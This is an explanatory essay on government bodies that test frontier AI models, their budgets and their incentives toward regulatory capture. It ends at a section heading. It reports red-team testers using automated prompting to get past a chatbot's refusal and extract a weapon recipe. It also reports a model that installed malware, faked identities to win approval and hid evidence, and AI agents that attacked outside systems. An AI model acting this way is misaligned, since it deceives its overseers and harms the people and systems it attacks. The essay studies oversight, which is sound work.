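# Government evaluators of frontier AI: their incentives and the risk of regulatory capture

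## The government bodies that test frontier AI and whom they answer to

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, known as developers, build these systems; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test what the systems can do, often before the public can use them. These public evaluators check whether a model could help a hacker or someone making a biological weapon. They also look for signs of loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. The evaluators work for the state, but the models belong to private companies, which in Britain and the United States can choose whether to submit them for testing.

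### Origins

Britain's institute came first. At a Downing Street meeting in 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of AI surprised even them. The institute grew out of that meeting, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The idea of a state tester therefore came partly from conversations with the heads of three firms whose models it now tests. The government's Foundation Model Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the official biography of one of the institute's leaders.

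The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. Its register of public bodies closes the entry for the *AI Safety Institute* on the same day. Ministers told Parliament that staff would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, and the government's current page for the *AI Security Institute* lists it there.

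The American body also dates from the 2023 summit and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the new center would "evaluate and enhance US innovation", as quoted in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. In autumn 2026 it took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

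### The path of an evaluation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the general public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The Star reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic gave access to. AISI gets pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a system before its release, under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

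The developer therefore controls the first step. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before its public release. In the same month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The developer's home government can also intervene. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that AISI regained access only after 17 days.

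AISI's staff run the tests. To test for biological risk, four of them asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon while a New York Times reporter watched. The chatbot refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. To test for cyber risk, staff had models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

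Loss of control is harder to test because testers need to see what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The AI Security Institute lists among its research topics whether models can conduct AI research alone, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Testers often work with versions that lack many of the public product's restrictions. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes one such exercise, in which a Mythos model tried to install malicious software, created fake identities to get its actions approved, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions. Researchers stopped it after about an hour.

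Accounts differ on how much AISI's testers know about the models they test. AISI claims on its website to have privileged access to developers' "development approaches", while The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both can be true if developers, who decide how much to disclose, discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

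The results then go to the developer, before any wider release. AISI's red team, the group that plays the attacker, broke through the safeguards of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and passed its findings to OpenAI. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says companies try to fix such faults and report back. But AISI cannot order a company to fix them.

AISI publishes some of its findings. Security experts widely cited its findings on Mythos, which came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot tell from its public reports alone how the published findings differ from the private ones.

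AISI does not make the final decision about release, and it neither approves nor bans models. Developers told a parliamentary inquiry that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers receive AISI's evidence and can propose laws, warn the public or put private pressure on a company, but no rule blocks a release after a bad test result.

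### Testing with and without the power to enforce

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and unlike AISI and CAISI, it enforces a law as well as testing models. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can first send a provider a binding request for documents under Article 91, with fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers fall short, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can then call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

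The office sent its first requests on 29 August. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

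These powers have a gap before a model's release, when AISI does its best-known work. Some lawyers hold that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office can demand a great deal, but mostly after release, whereas AISI can demand nothing but often sees the model earlier.

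CAISSI's legal position resembles AISI's, but it sits under a more powerful department. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026). The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework whose details it does not plan to publish, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. CAISSI cannot block a release, but the Commerce Department can come close. In June 2026 the department used export restrictions against Anthropic, and two of the company's models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

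The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has had no permanent director since July, and Arvind Raman, who heads its parent institute, is filling in.

AISI is in a steadier position. Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser on AI who helped set up the institute, became its director in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). The announcement of a letter to the prime minister on 30 November gives the title of director to both de Zoete and the chief strategy officer, Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

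The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government decision; no frontier AI statute | Executive action of 2023, revised in 2025 | EU AI Act |
| Power to compel access | None; voluntary agreements | None of its own; voluntary agreements and a White House request for models 30 days before release | Yes: binding information requests and its own evaluations |
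| Power to block a release | None | None; the Commerce Department has used export restrictions | No approval before release; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Publication practice | Publishes some findings, keeps others within government and companies | No longer publishes its safety reports, according to ABC News | Has not named the recipients of its August requests, according to Mondaq |
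| Who appoints the head | The government | The Commerce Department | The European Commission |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | Arvind Raman (acting) | A Commission official |

For every evaluator in the table, the executive that houses it also picks its head. These heads lack the protection given to the leaders of central banks and courts, whose terms the government of the day cannot easily cut short.

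The Star reports that Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, India, China and Australia have formed similar institutes, and that AISI has often helped other countries set theirs up. Australia's institute, among the newest, is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its job is to monitor and test AI and share what it learns. It is not an independent regulator, the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026) reported when Kate Conroy became the institute's first general manager in May 2026.

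### Several masters and a supplier

Economists can analyze these bodies using public choice theory, which assumes that officials, politicians and voters pursue their own interests in government, as people do in markets. Officials need not be corrupt or lazy for the theory to apply. It predicts much the same budget requests from a director who wants more money because she believes in the work as from one who wants it for her own benefit.

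In a principal-agent relationship, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more and may want something different. When a minister asks AISI whether a new model could help a terrorist, the minister is the principal and AISI is the agent. The minister cannot repeat the tests, so must judge the answer by other signs, such as the staff's reputation or whether a rival body agrees.

The difficulty comes from information asymmetry at two points. The developer knows more about its model than AISI does, and AISI knows more than the minister. An error can enter at either point. The evaluator can raise a false alarm about a safe system or miss the danger in an unsafe one. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve an interest group, usually the industry it oversees, instead of the public interest.

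AISI has several principals, unlike the textbook case, which has one. Its director works within the Cabinet Office. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026). The prime minister has his own AI Taskforce, the security agencies use AISI's results, and Parliament also wants answers.

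These people do not all want the same thing. The July reorganisation made the Cabinet Office responsible both for AISI and for spreading AI through the civil service, while the Taskforce is to seek out AI's benefits for growth. A finding that a widely used model is unsafe would help one part of the department's work but embarrass the people responsible for another. AISI is also close to the people who make AI policy. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such an arrangement gets worrying results to the prime minister quickly, but it also gives the evaluator's leaders a stake in the policy that those results might disrupt.

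CAISI's lines of authority are more complicated. It is part of the Commerce Department, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and members of Congress have asked why its reports stopped. The EU's AI Office has the simplest chain of command because it acts for the European Commission under the AI Act. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems.

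Developers cannot give a public evaluator orders, but it depends on them for the models it tests. A food inspector has the legal right to enter a kitchen even if the owner objects, whereas AISI has no legal power to obtain models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants ministers to use AISI's evidence to decide which risks are acceptable, and a separate regulator to enforce the decision. That would keep AISI out of enforcement, which might preserve some of the developer goodwill it now relies on.

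The British government is divided over whether to make AI testing mandatory. In October 2026 it tabled a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Smith (2026) complained about this in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Yet on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against forcing developers by law to accept independent testing. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports him saying that the best models come from the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to them if it made testing a legal requirement.

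There is a little evidence on how much developers avoid places with stricter rules. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The difference is in the direction Reynolds fears, but it is only four percentage points, and most firms still released in Europe. The figures also concern products on sale, not models lent to a government laboratory. A developer that wants European customers has a reason to accept European law, but no comparable reason to give AISI early access to its models.

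## Do evaluators' budgets grow as bureaucracy theory predicts?

AISI has several times the budget of its American counterpart, although the best-known companies whose models it tests are American. The amount of testing needed cannot explain the gap. Since the 1960s, economists have had a formal theory of how public bodies get their money, and it predicts that these bodies grow too large.

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, worked out what would happen if the head of a public body, or bureau, sought the largest possible budget. He developed the argument in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Officials might want a higher salary, a good reputation, power or the freedom to make changes. Niskanen argued that all of these grow with the budget, so even a public-spirited official would try to enlarge it.

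### Niskanen's model

A bureau offers a year's work for a year's budget, and the government must accept or reject the whole package, unlike a shop's customer, who can choose how many items to buy at a set price. In the model, the government knows how much the work is worth to it, but only the bureau knows the lowest cost of doing it. The government accepts any package worth at least its price, so the bureau can keep adding work until it has used up all the benefit the government would have gained from a smaller package.

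Suppose an evaluator carries out Q evaluations a year. Their total value to the government is

B(Q) = aQ − bQ²

and their lowest total cost is

C(Q) = cQ + dQ².

Each further evaluation is worth less than the one before, perhaps because the evaluator tests the most dangerous models first. Each also costs more, perhaps because skilled testers become harder to find. (Niskanen writes b/2 where this version has b, which changes the formulas slightly.)

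The government does best if the evaluator stops where the next evaluation is worth exactly what it costs. That is where a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, which gives

Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d).

The bureau wants the largest budget it can get. The government will pay no more than B(Q), and the bureau cannot do the work for less than C(Q), so the bureau expands until the two are equal. Setting aQ − bQ² equal to cQ + dQ² and dividing by Q gives

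Q = (a − c) / (b + d),

which is exactly twice the efficient number.

Take a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, with money in thousands of pounds.

| Evaluations a year | Value to the government, and so the largest budget it will accept | Lowest cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,500 | −1,000 |

The public does best at 20 evaluations, which cost £800,000 and are worth £1.6m, leaving a surplus of £800,000. The bureau does 40 and gets £2.4m for them, three times the cost of the efficient number, and the surplus disappears. The fortieth evaluation costs £99,000 and is worth £21,000. The loss comes from doing the last 20 evaluations, and an auditor looking for padding would find none, because the bureau does every test as cheaply as it can.

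The bureau produces less than double the efficient number of evaluations if their total value to the government peaks before their costs exceed the budget. In the example, the value peaks at 50 evaluations. If costs rose more slowly, with d = 0.2, the budget would still cover 66 evaluations, but the bureau would stop at 50 because the government would pay less for any larger number. The efficient number would be about 33, so the bureau would produce about 50% more than that. In general, this limit applies when a(b − d) is greater than 2bc. The bureau would also receive £2.5m for work that costs £1.5m, and Niskanen pointed out that a bureau in this position has no reason to discover its own lowest costs, let alone reveal them.

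The excess is also smaller when the bureau's costs rise because it bids up the price of scarce inputs, such as expert staff. Part of its spending is then extra income for those suppliers, a transfer that uses up no resources. In Niskanen's numerical example, such a bureau produces 167 units where competing firms would produce 100.

The most important assumption for AI is that the government can only accept or reject a bureau's offer. A minister who can learn the cost of an evaluation from another country's institute, or buy one from a private laboratory, can turn down the package of 40 evaluations and offer £800,000 for 20. Niskanen himself thought bureaus with close competitors would be relatively efficient. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* challenged the claim that a budget-maximizing bureau always produces more than a private industry would.

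### Other accounts of what officials want

An official who reaches Niskanen's 40 evaluations has a large operation but needs the whole budget to pay for it. In 1974 the Canadian economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected that officials would rather keep some slack, meaning money beyond the lowest cost of the work, which they could spend on comfortable offices, extra staff or projects of their own.

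The last column of the table shows how much this changes the prediction. An evaluator that cared only about slack would do 20 evaluations, the efficient number, but charge £1.6m for £800,000 of work. One that wanted both slack and size might do 30 and keep £600,000 as slack. An auditor could look for Niskanen's problem by asking whether the government needed all the evaluations, and for slack by asking why each one cost so much.

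Niskanen later accepted much of this criticism. In a 1991 retrospective essay, he concluded that officials try to maximize their discretionary budget, which is the difference between the funding they receive and the minimum cost of the work. An AI evaluator would not necessarily waste this money. Its staff might use it to study a danger that ministers didn't know enough to ask about, though an outsider would struggle to tell such a study from a pet project.

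Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, doubted that senior officials would fight for a larger budget. Everyone in a bureau shares the benefit of more money, but only the few who campaign for it bear the effort and the risk. Dunleavy argued that senior officials would work on improving their own jobs instead. In his bureau-shaping model, they would rather work in a small elite unit, with interesting work and close to political power, than in a large organisation where more can go wrong. They hand routine work to other agencies or contractors.

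AISI looks much like the unit that officials in Dunleavy's theory would design. It does original research, its vice-chair advises the prime minister's AI Taskforce, and it doesn't process licences or collect fines. The parliamentary committee's proposal for a separate regulator to enforce AI rules would keep AISI out of that routine work. Dunleavy's theory predicts that AISI's officials would welcome the proposal, while Niskanen's predicts that they would want the regulator's budget for themselves.

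### Tests on older agencies

Niskanen admitted that his claims would be hard to test, especially for a bureau that is the only producer of its service. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, found an indirect way. If a bureau expands until its budget only just covers its costs, total spending should rise when the service becomes cheaper to produce, because the bureau turns the saving into more output. In the example above, cutting c from 20 to 10 raises the bureau's output from 40 to 45 and its budget from £2.4m to £2.475m. Existing studies of public services fit neither this pattern nor what the model implies about public employment.

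Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, collected studies of budget outcomes, public sector unions, and officials' votes and political attitudes. The evidence partly supported Niskanen. Agencies usually ask for more money, but it is much less clear that they get it or that their officials gain personally when they do. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, still remarked that scholars had done comparatively little to test either theory.

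Senior American officials do not sound like budget maximizers in surveys. In 1996 and 1997 the researcher Dolan surveyed the public and members of the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the US civil service. According to Government Executive (2002), the officials favoured less spending than the public did, even on their own agencies' programmes. Career officials at the health department wanted to spend less than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, and thought public schools more deserving of an increase. Officials give up nothing by favouring restraint in a survey, and the same people may push for as much money as they can get when they draft next year's budget. The result still counts against the idea that running a programme makes an official want to enlarge it whatever the expense.

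Niskanen's argument also depends on officials gaining from growth, and pay is the easiest gain to measure. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, Johnson and Libecap (1989) found no significant positive link between agency growth and salaries in a random sample of white-collar federal employees. Civil service rules insulated most of these employees from changes in their agency's budget.

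Their sample included many junior staff, however, and senior staff negotiate budgets. In *Are Bureaucrats Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, Boyle and Rademaker (2016) studied the chief executives of 69 New Zealand councils between 2006 and 2010. Chief executives earned a little over 1% more where their council spent 10% more per resident on staff. Other council revenue made no clear difference to their pay. In 41 of the 45 councils whose chief had served at least three years in a row, pay and staff spending moved in the same direction. Boyle and Rademaker interpret this as a reward for empire-building, though they could not rule out that chiefs with more staff have harder jobs.

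Enikolopov (2011), in a paper also titled *Are Bureaucrats Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, followed 651 city managers, the appointed officials who run many US cities, and concluded that their pay rose with city growth because councils were rewarding good management. A 10% rise in a city's tax revenue was associated with a 0.4% rise in its manager's pay, and a 10% rise in population with a 1.6% to 1.9% rise. But pay did not respond to growth caused by outside economic shocks, and managers whose cities had grown also earned more in their next city.

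Under either reading, a larger budget would raise the director's pay only slightly. If AISI's staff budget grew by half and its director's pay followed the New Zealand pattern, the director would earn about 5% more, which is a weak motive for anyone who could work for a developer instead. If AISI's leaders want a larger institute, they more likely want it for research, influence or public safety, motives that Niskanen allowed for.

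### The budgets of AISI and CAISI

The taskforce that became AISI started in 2023 with £100m, and the institute's funding has since run at about £66m a year. In 2025 the government awarded it £240m. That would be £60m a year if spread over four years, slightly less than before, or £80m a year over three, a rise of about a fifth. Neither figure looks like the runaway growth often associated with Niskanen's theory, especially as the models AISI tests became far more capable over the same period.

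The large increase came in the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120m to test new systems and develop technical standards. The announcement doesn't specify how many years the money covers. Spread over three years, it would add £40m a year, or about 60% of AISI's earlier annual funding. Over four years, it would add £30m a year.

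The timing suggests that events outside AISI drove the increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked it to growing concern about AI and cyberattacks. It emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health website. Days before the Budget, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

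A budget that rises after a scare is consistent with both Niskanen's model and an efficient government. Suppose the scare raises a, the value of the first evaluation, from 100 to 120. A government that bought only the efficient amount of testing would increase its spending from £800,000 to £1.125m, or by 41%. A government that accepted Niskanen's package would increase its spending from £2.4m to £3.5m, or by 46%. These growth rates are too similar to tell the two governments apart. The theory is about the level of spending, so testing it requires knowing what AISI's least useful evaluation is worth and what it costs.

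How ministers divided the new money is more informative. AISI got less than a third of the funding for AI security, which totalled more than £415m by the count in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Most of the rest went to other bodies and schemes, including a £100m AI Biosecurity Lab and a £70m centre for finding weaknesses in computer networks. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

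That last job is close to AISI's own work on loss of control, and a bureau trying to grow would have wanted it. AISI may have asked for it and been refused, or its leaders may have been glad to leave emergency response to someone else, as Dunleavy would expect. Either way, ministers did not face a single supplier offering a single package, and they will be able to compare AISI with the new bodies.

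The American record fits Niskanen's theory less well. CAISI received $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. After inflation, that was a cut. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center also has a $10m loan outside its normal funding, split over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan brought CAISI's funding for the year to about $15m.

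The loan probably explains why press comparisons of the two institutes disagree. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while another press figure is eight times. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120m to $161m, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate AISI's £66m is worth about $89m, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15m with the loan and 8.9 times its $10m without it. If the £240m award is instead counted as £60m a year, AISI has about $80m, or eight times the $10m that Congress provided. So the higher figure probably leaves out the loan, and neither includes the October increase. With another £30m or £40m a year, AISI would have about nine times CAISI's $15m, and 13 or 14 times its regular funding.

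Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. With almost six times the money, it has up to twice as much to spend per person. The difference could pay for computing, outside research or higher salaries, or it could be the slack that Migué and Bélanger described. Comparing totals is not enough to tell which. The EU's AI Office has no comparable series because its staff both test models and enforce the law, and a total for the office would mix the two.

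Niskanen suggested comparing a bureau with one that makes a similar product in another jurisdiction, and AISI and CAISI nearly fit that description. Both test the same companies' models, and both know more about testing than the politicians who fund them. If that advantage were enough to secure a large budget, CAISI should have one too. But its funding stayed flat for three years while AI became one of the most prominent subjects in Washington. Whatever the political reasons, which a later section covers, CAISI could not dictate its budget to Congress and the White House.

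Some of the pressure for a larger American budget has come from the politicians who would provide it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to put CAISI into law, said the center would eventually need closer to $100m a year. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported that amount. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more resources. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, made the same case in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026). Officials often lobby in private, so CAISI may have encouraged some of this. But in Niskanen's model the legislature waits for the bureau to propose a budget, whereas here legislators themselves proposed ten times the bureau's current one.

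They did not get it; the bill provides $20m a year. Transformer attributes this to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100m but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Niskanen expected a legislature's ignorance of costs to produce budgets that were too large, but here Obernolte treated it as a reason to wait.

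The next American budget was also uncertain. In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting $993m from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, but FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* noted that Congress had largely ignored earlier proposals of this kind. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the bill that funds the Commerce Department for fiscal 2027.

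There is some sign that AISI's extra money buys something useful, as one would expect if the American budget is too small. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is a rough measure, since developers choose what to include in those reports and CAISI may have shared findings privately. Still, it suggests that CAISI could have done more useful work with more money, whereas Niskanen's theory predicts that a bureau will be funded past the point where extra work is worth its cost. Nobody has the data to tell whether AISI has passed that point.

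Niskanen's model makes one prediction that future accounts could test. He expected bureaus to watch their costs closely when they are new and to stop caring about costs when demand rises rapidly. AISI was new in 2023 and faced a rapid rise in demand in 2026. If its cost per evaluation now rises without its tests becoming deeper or harder, that will be some evidence for the theory. Parliament would need AISI to publish what it spends on each kind of test to check this.

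### Industry support for a larger evaluator

Parts of the technology industry campaigned for AISI to have more money, which companies rarely do for their overseer. The trade association techUK asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury and later called the £120m a "welcome win". It described the institute as one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI and a real source of expertise and influence. A regional head of Veeam, a data-protection company, singled out the AISI money for praise in ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). OpenAI, whose models AISI tests, has also argued for more evaluator funding.

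These supporters have different interests. Much of the industry that techUK represents buys frontier models and builds products on them. Those firms gain when a competent public body checks the models, as airlines gain from aircraft inspections. Their support is therefore weak evidence on whether AISI is under the developers' influence.

Support from OpenAI is more ambiguous, because companies with different motives would all ask for a larger AISI budget. AISI's testers give developers expert work at public expense, such as the attack on ChatGPT's safeguards. A company that takes safety seriously would want more of this, as would one that mainly wanted to tell customers that the British government had tested its product. Another might hope that a well-funded institute without legal powers would persuade Parliament that a regulator was unnecessary.

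If the extra money came with the power to demand access to models or publish results without companies' permission, the company that wanted better tests should still support a larger AISI, unless it feared for its trade secrets. The company hoping to avoid regulation should lose interest. When companies ask only for more AISI funding, we cannot tell which motive they have. Opposition would not be much easier to interpret, since companies dislike incompetent overseers as well as strict ones.

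Niskanen had a simpler explanation for outside support. He expected a bureau's suppliers to help it campaign for a larger budget, because they receive part of the money. AI developers can be an evaluator's suppliers as well as the companies it tests. The new Biosecurity Lab has £100m of public money behind it and will receive up to £200m in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The credits are a gift, at least for now, and they go to the lab instead of AISI. But if the lab builds its methods around these models, it may have to buy access when the credits run out, which would give both companies a commercial reason to support its next budget.

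## What an evaluator gains by reporting danger or safety

An agency that wants a larger budget has a reason to make its subject look important, and an AI evaluator can do that most easily by finding danger. But its interests can affect what the public hears even if it never distorts a result. Tests usually give the evaluator only a rough probability that a system is dangerous, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be to justify a warning. Two honest evaluators can agree on the evidence and still decide differently because they would face different consequences for a mistake.

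### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, F the evaluator's cost of a false alarm and M its cost of a missed danger. A warning turns out to be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Silence has an expected cost of pM. The evaluator does better by warning when

(1 − p)F < pM,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If public attention doubles both, the threshold stays where it was.

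Suppose a false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 3. Society is then better off with a warning whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. An evaluator that newspapers and politicians would blame for a disaster might lose 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a missed danger, which lowers its threshold for warning to 0.10. If the evaluator instead fears offending developers, it might lose 9 from a false alarm and 3 from a missed danger, and it will keep quiet until p passes 0.75.

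When the probability of danger is 0.15, the evaluator that fears blame issues a warning, which has an expected loss to society of 0.85, compared with 0.45 for silence. When the probability is 0.5, the evaluator that fears developers stays silent, and the expected loss is 1.5 instead of 0.5. All the evaluators would make the same decision about a system with a probability of 0.02 or 0.98. Incentives therefore matter most where the evidence is least clear, as it often is for loss of control.

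The table applies these thresholds to 100 systems whose probabilities of danger range evenly from 0 to 1.

| Evaluator | Threshold | Warnings | False alarms | Missed dangers | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's costs (1 and 3) | 0.25 | 75 | 28.1 | 3.1 | 37.5 |
| Fears blame for disasters (1 and 9) | 0.10 | 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 42.0 |
| Fears offending developers (9 and 3) | 0.75 | 25 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 87.5 |

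Here too, excessive caution adds 12% to society's losses, while excessive deference to developers more than doubles them. The result depends on the mix of systems being evaluated. If every system had a 10% to 25% probability of being dangerous, the evaluator that feared developers would always choose correctly, and the one that feared blame would always choose wrongly.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by publishing the probability p and letting ministers apply society's threshold. But few tests produce a defensible number, and an evaluator that instead writes "could" or "is likely to" is again choosing how strongly to warn.

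### The two errors in drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and critics have long accused it of being more afraid to approve a harmful drug than to delay a good one. If it approves a harmful drug, reporters can find the victims and Congress can hold hearings. Patients who die because a good drug was delayed die of a disease they already had, and their families seldom know that a treatment was awaiting approval. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* points out that both errors hurt the public but have very different consequences for the regulator. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says the victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard". In terms of the rule, the FDA has a high M and a low F.

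People with AIDS were an exception. They organised and protested, and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* acknowledges that officials faced some criticism for withholding drugs from them. This supports the critics' explanation, since the FDA came under more pressure once the victims of delay became visible.

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance has been the main source of its power and also one of its limits. Part of that reputation dates from the early 1960s, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that the public believes the agency has kept it safe. One bad approval puts that belief at risk,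 so a reputation for vigilance raises M.

Reputation can also push the FDA to rush. Drug reviews have deadlines, which were introduced along with the fees that companies pay. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline arrives. The FDA then fears criticism for being slow. He and his colleagues calculated that doubling the penalty for a missed deadline could increase the resulting error fourfold or more. Legislators can therefore change a regulator's threshold, sometimes by more than they intend.

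Judging whether the FDA is too cautious requires an estimate of how much its errors harm society. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses American data on the burden of disease to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and to find the clinical trial design with the lowest expected harm. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. A 2015 version of the analysis, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, found that the best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective therapy, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

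(These percentages are not values of p. They measure how often a useless drug would get through, whereas p is the probability that a particular product is dangerous. Both kinds of threshold depend on the relative cost of the two errors.)

A regulator that cared only about visible victims would be too strict about every disease. The 2.5% standard is too strict for one cancer and too lenient for another, which looks more like the result of applying a single rule to very different illnesses. The analysis also covers only the conventional standard, not the FDA's actual decisions, and the agency can accept weaker evidence for a drug against a fatal disease. The critics have a strong case about deadly illnesses without treatments, but the numbers don't show that the FDA is too cautious in general.

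### Warnings from a body that cannot block a release

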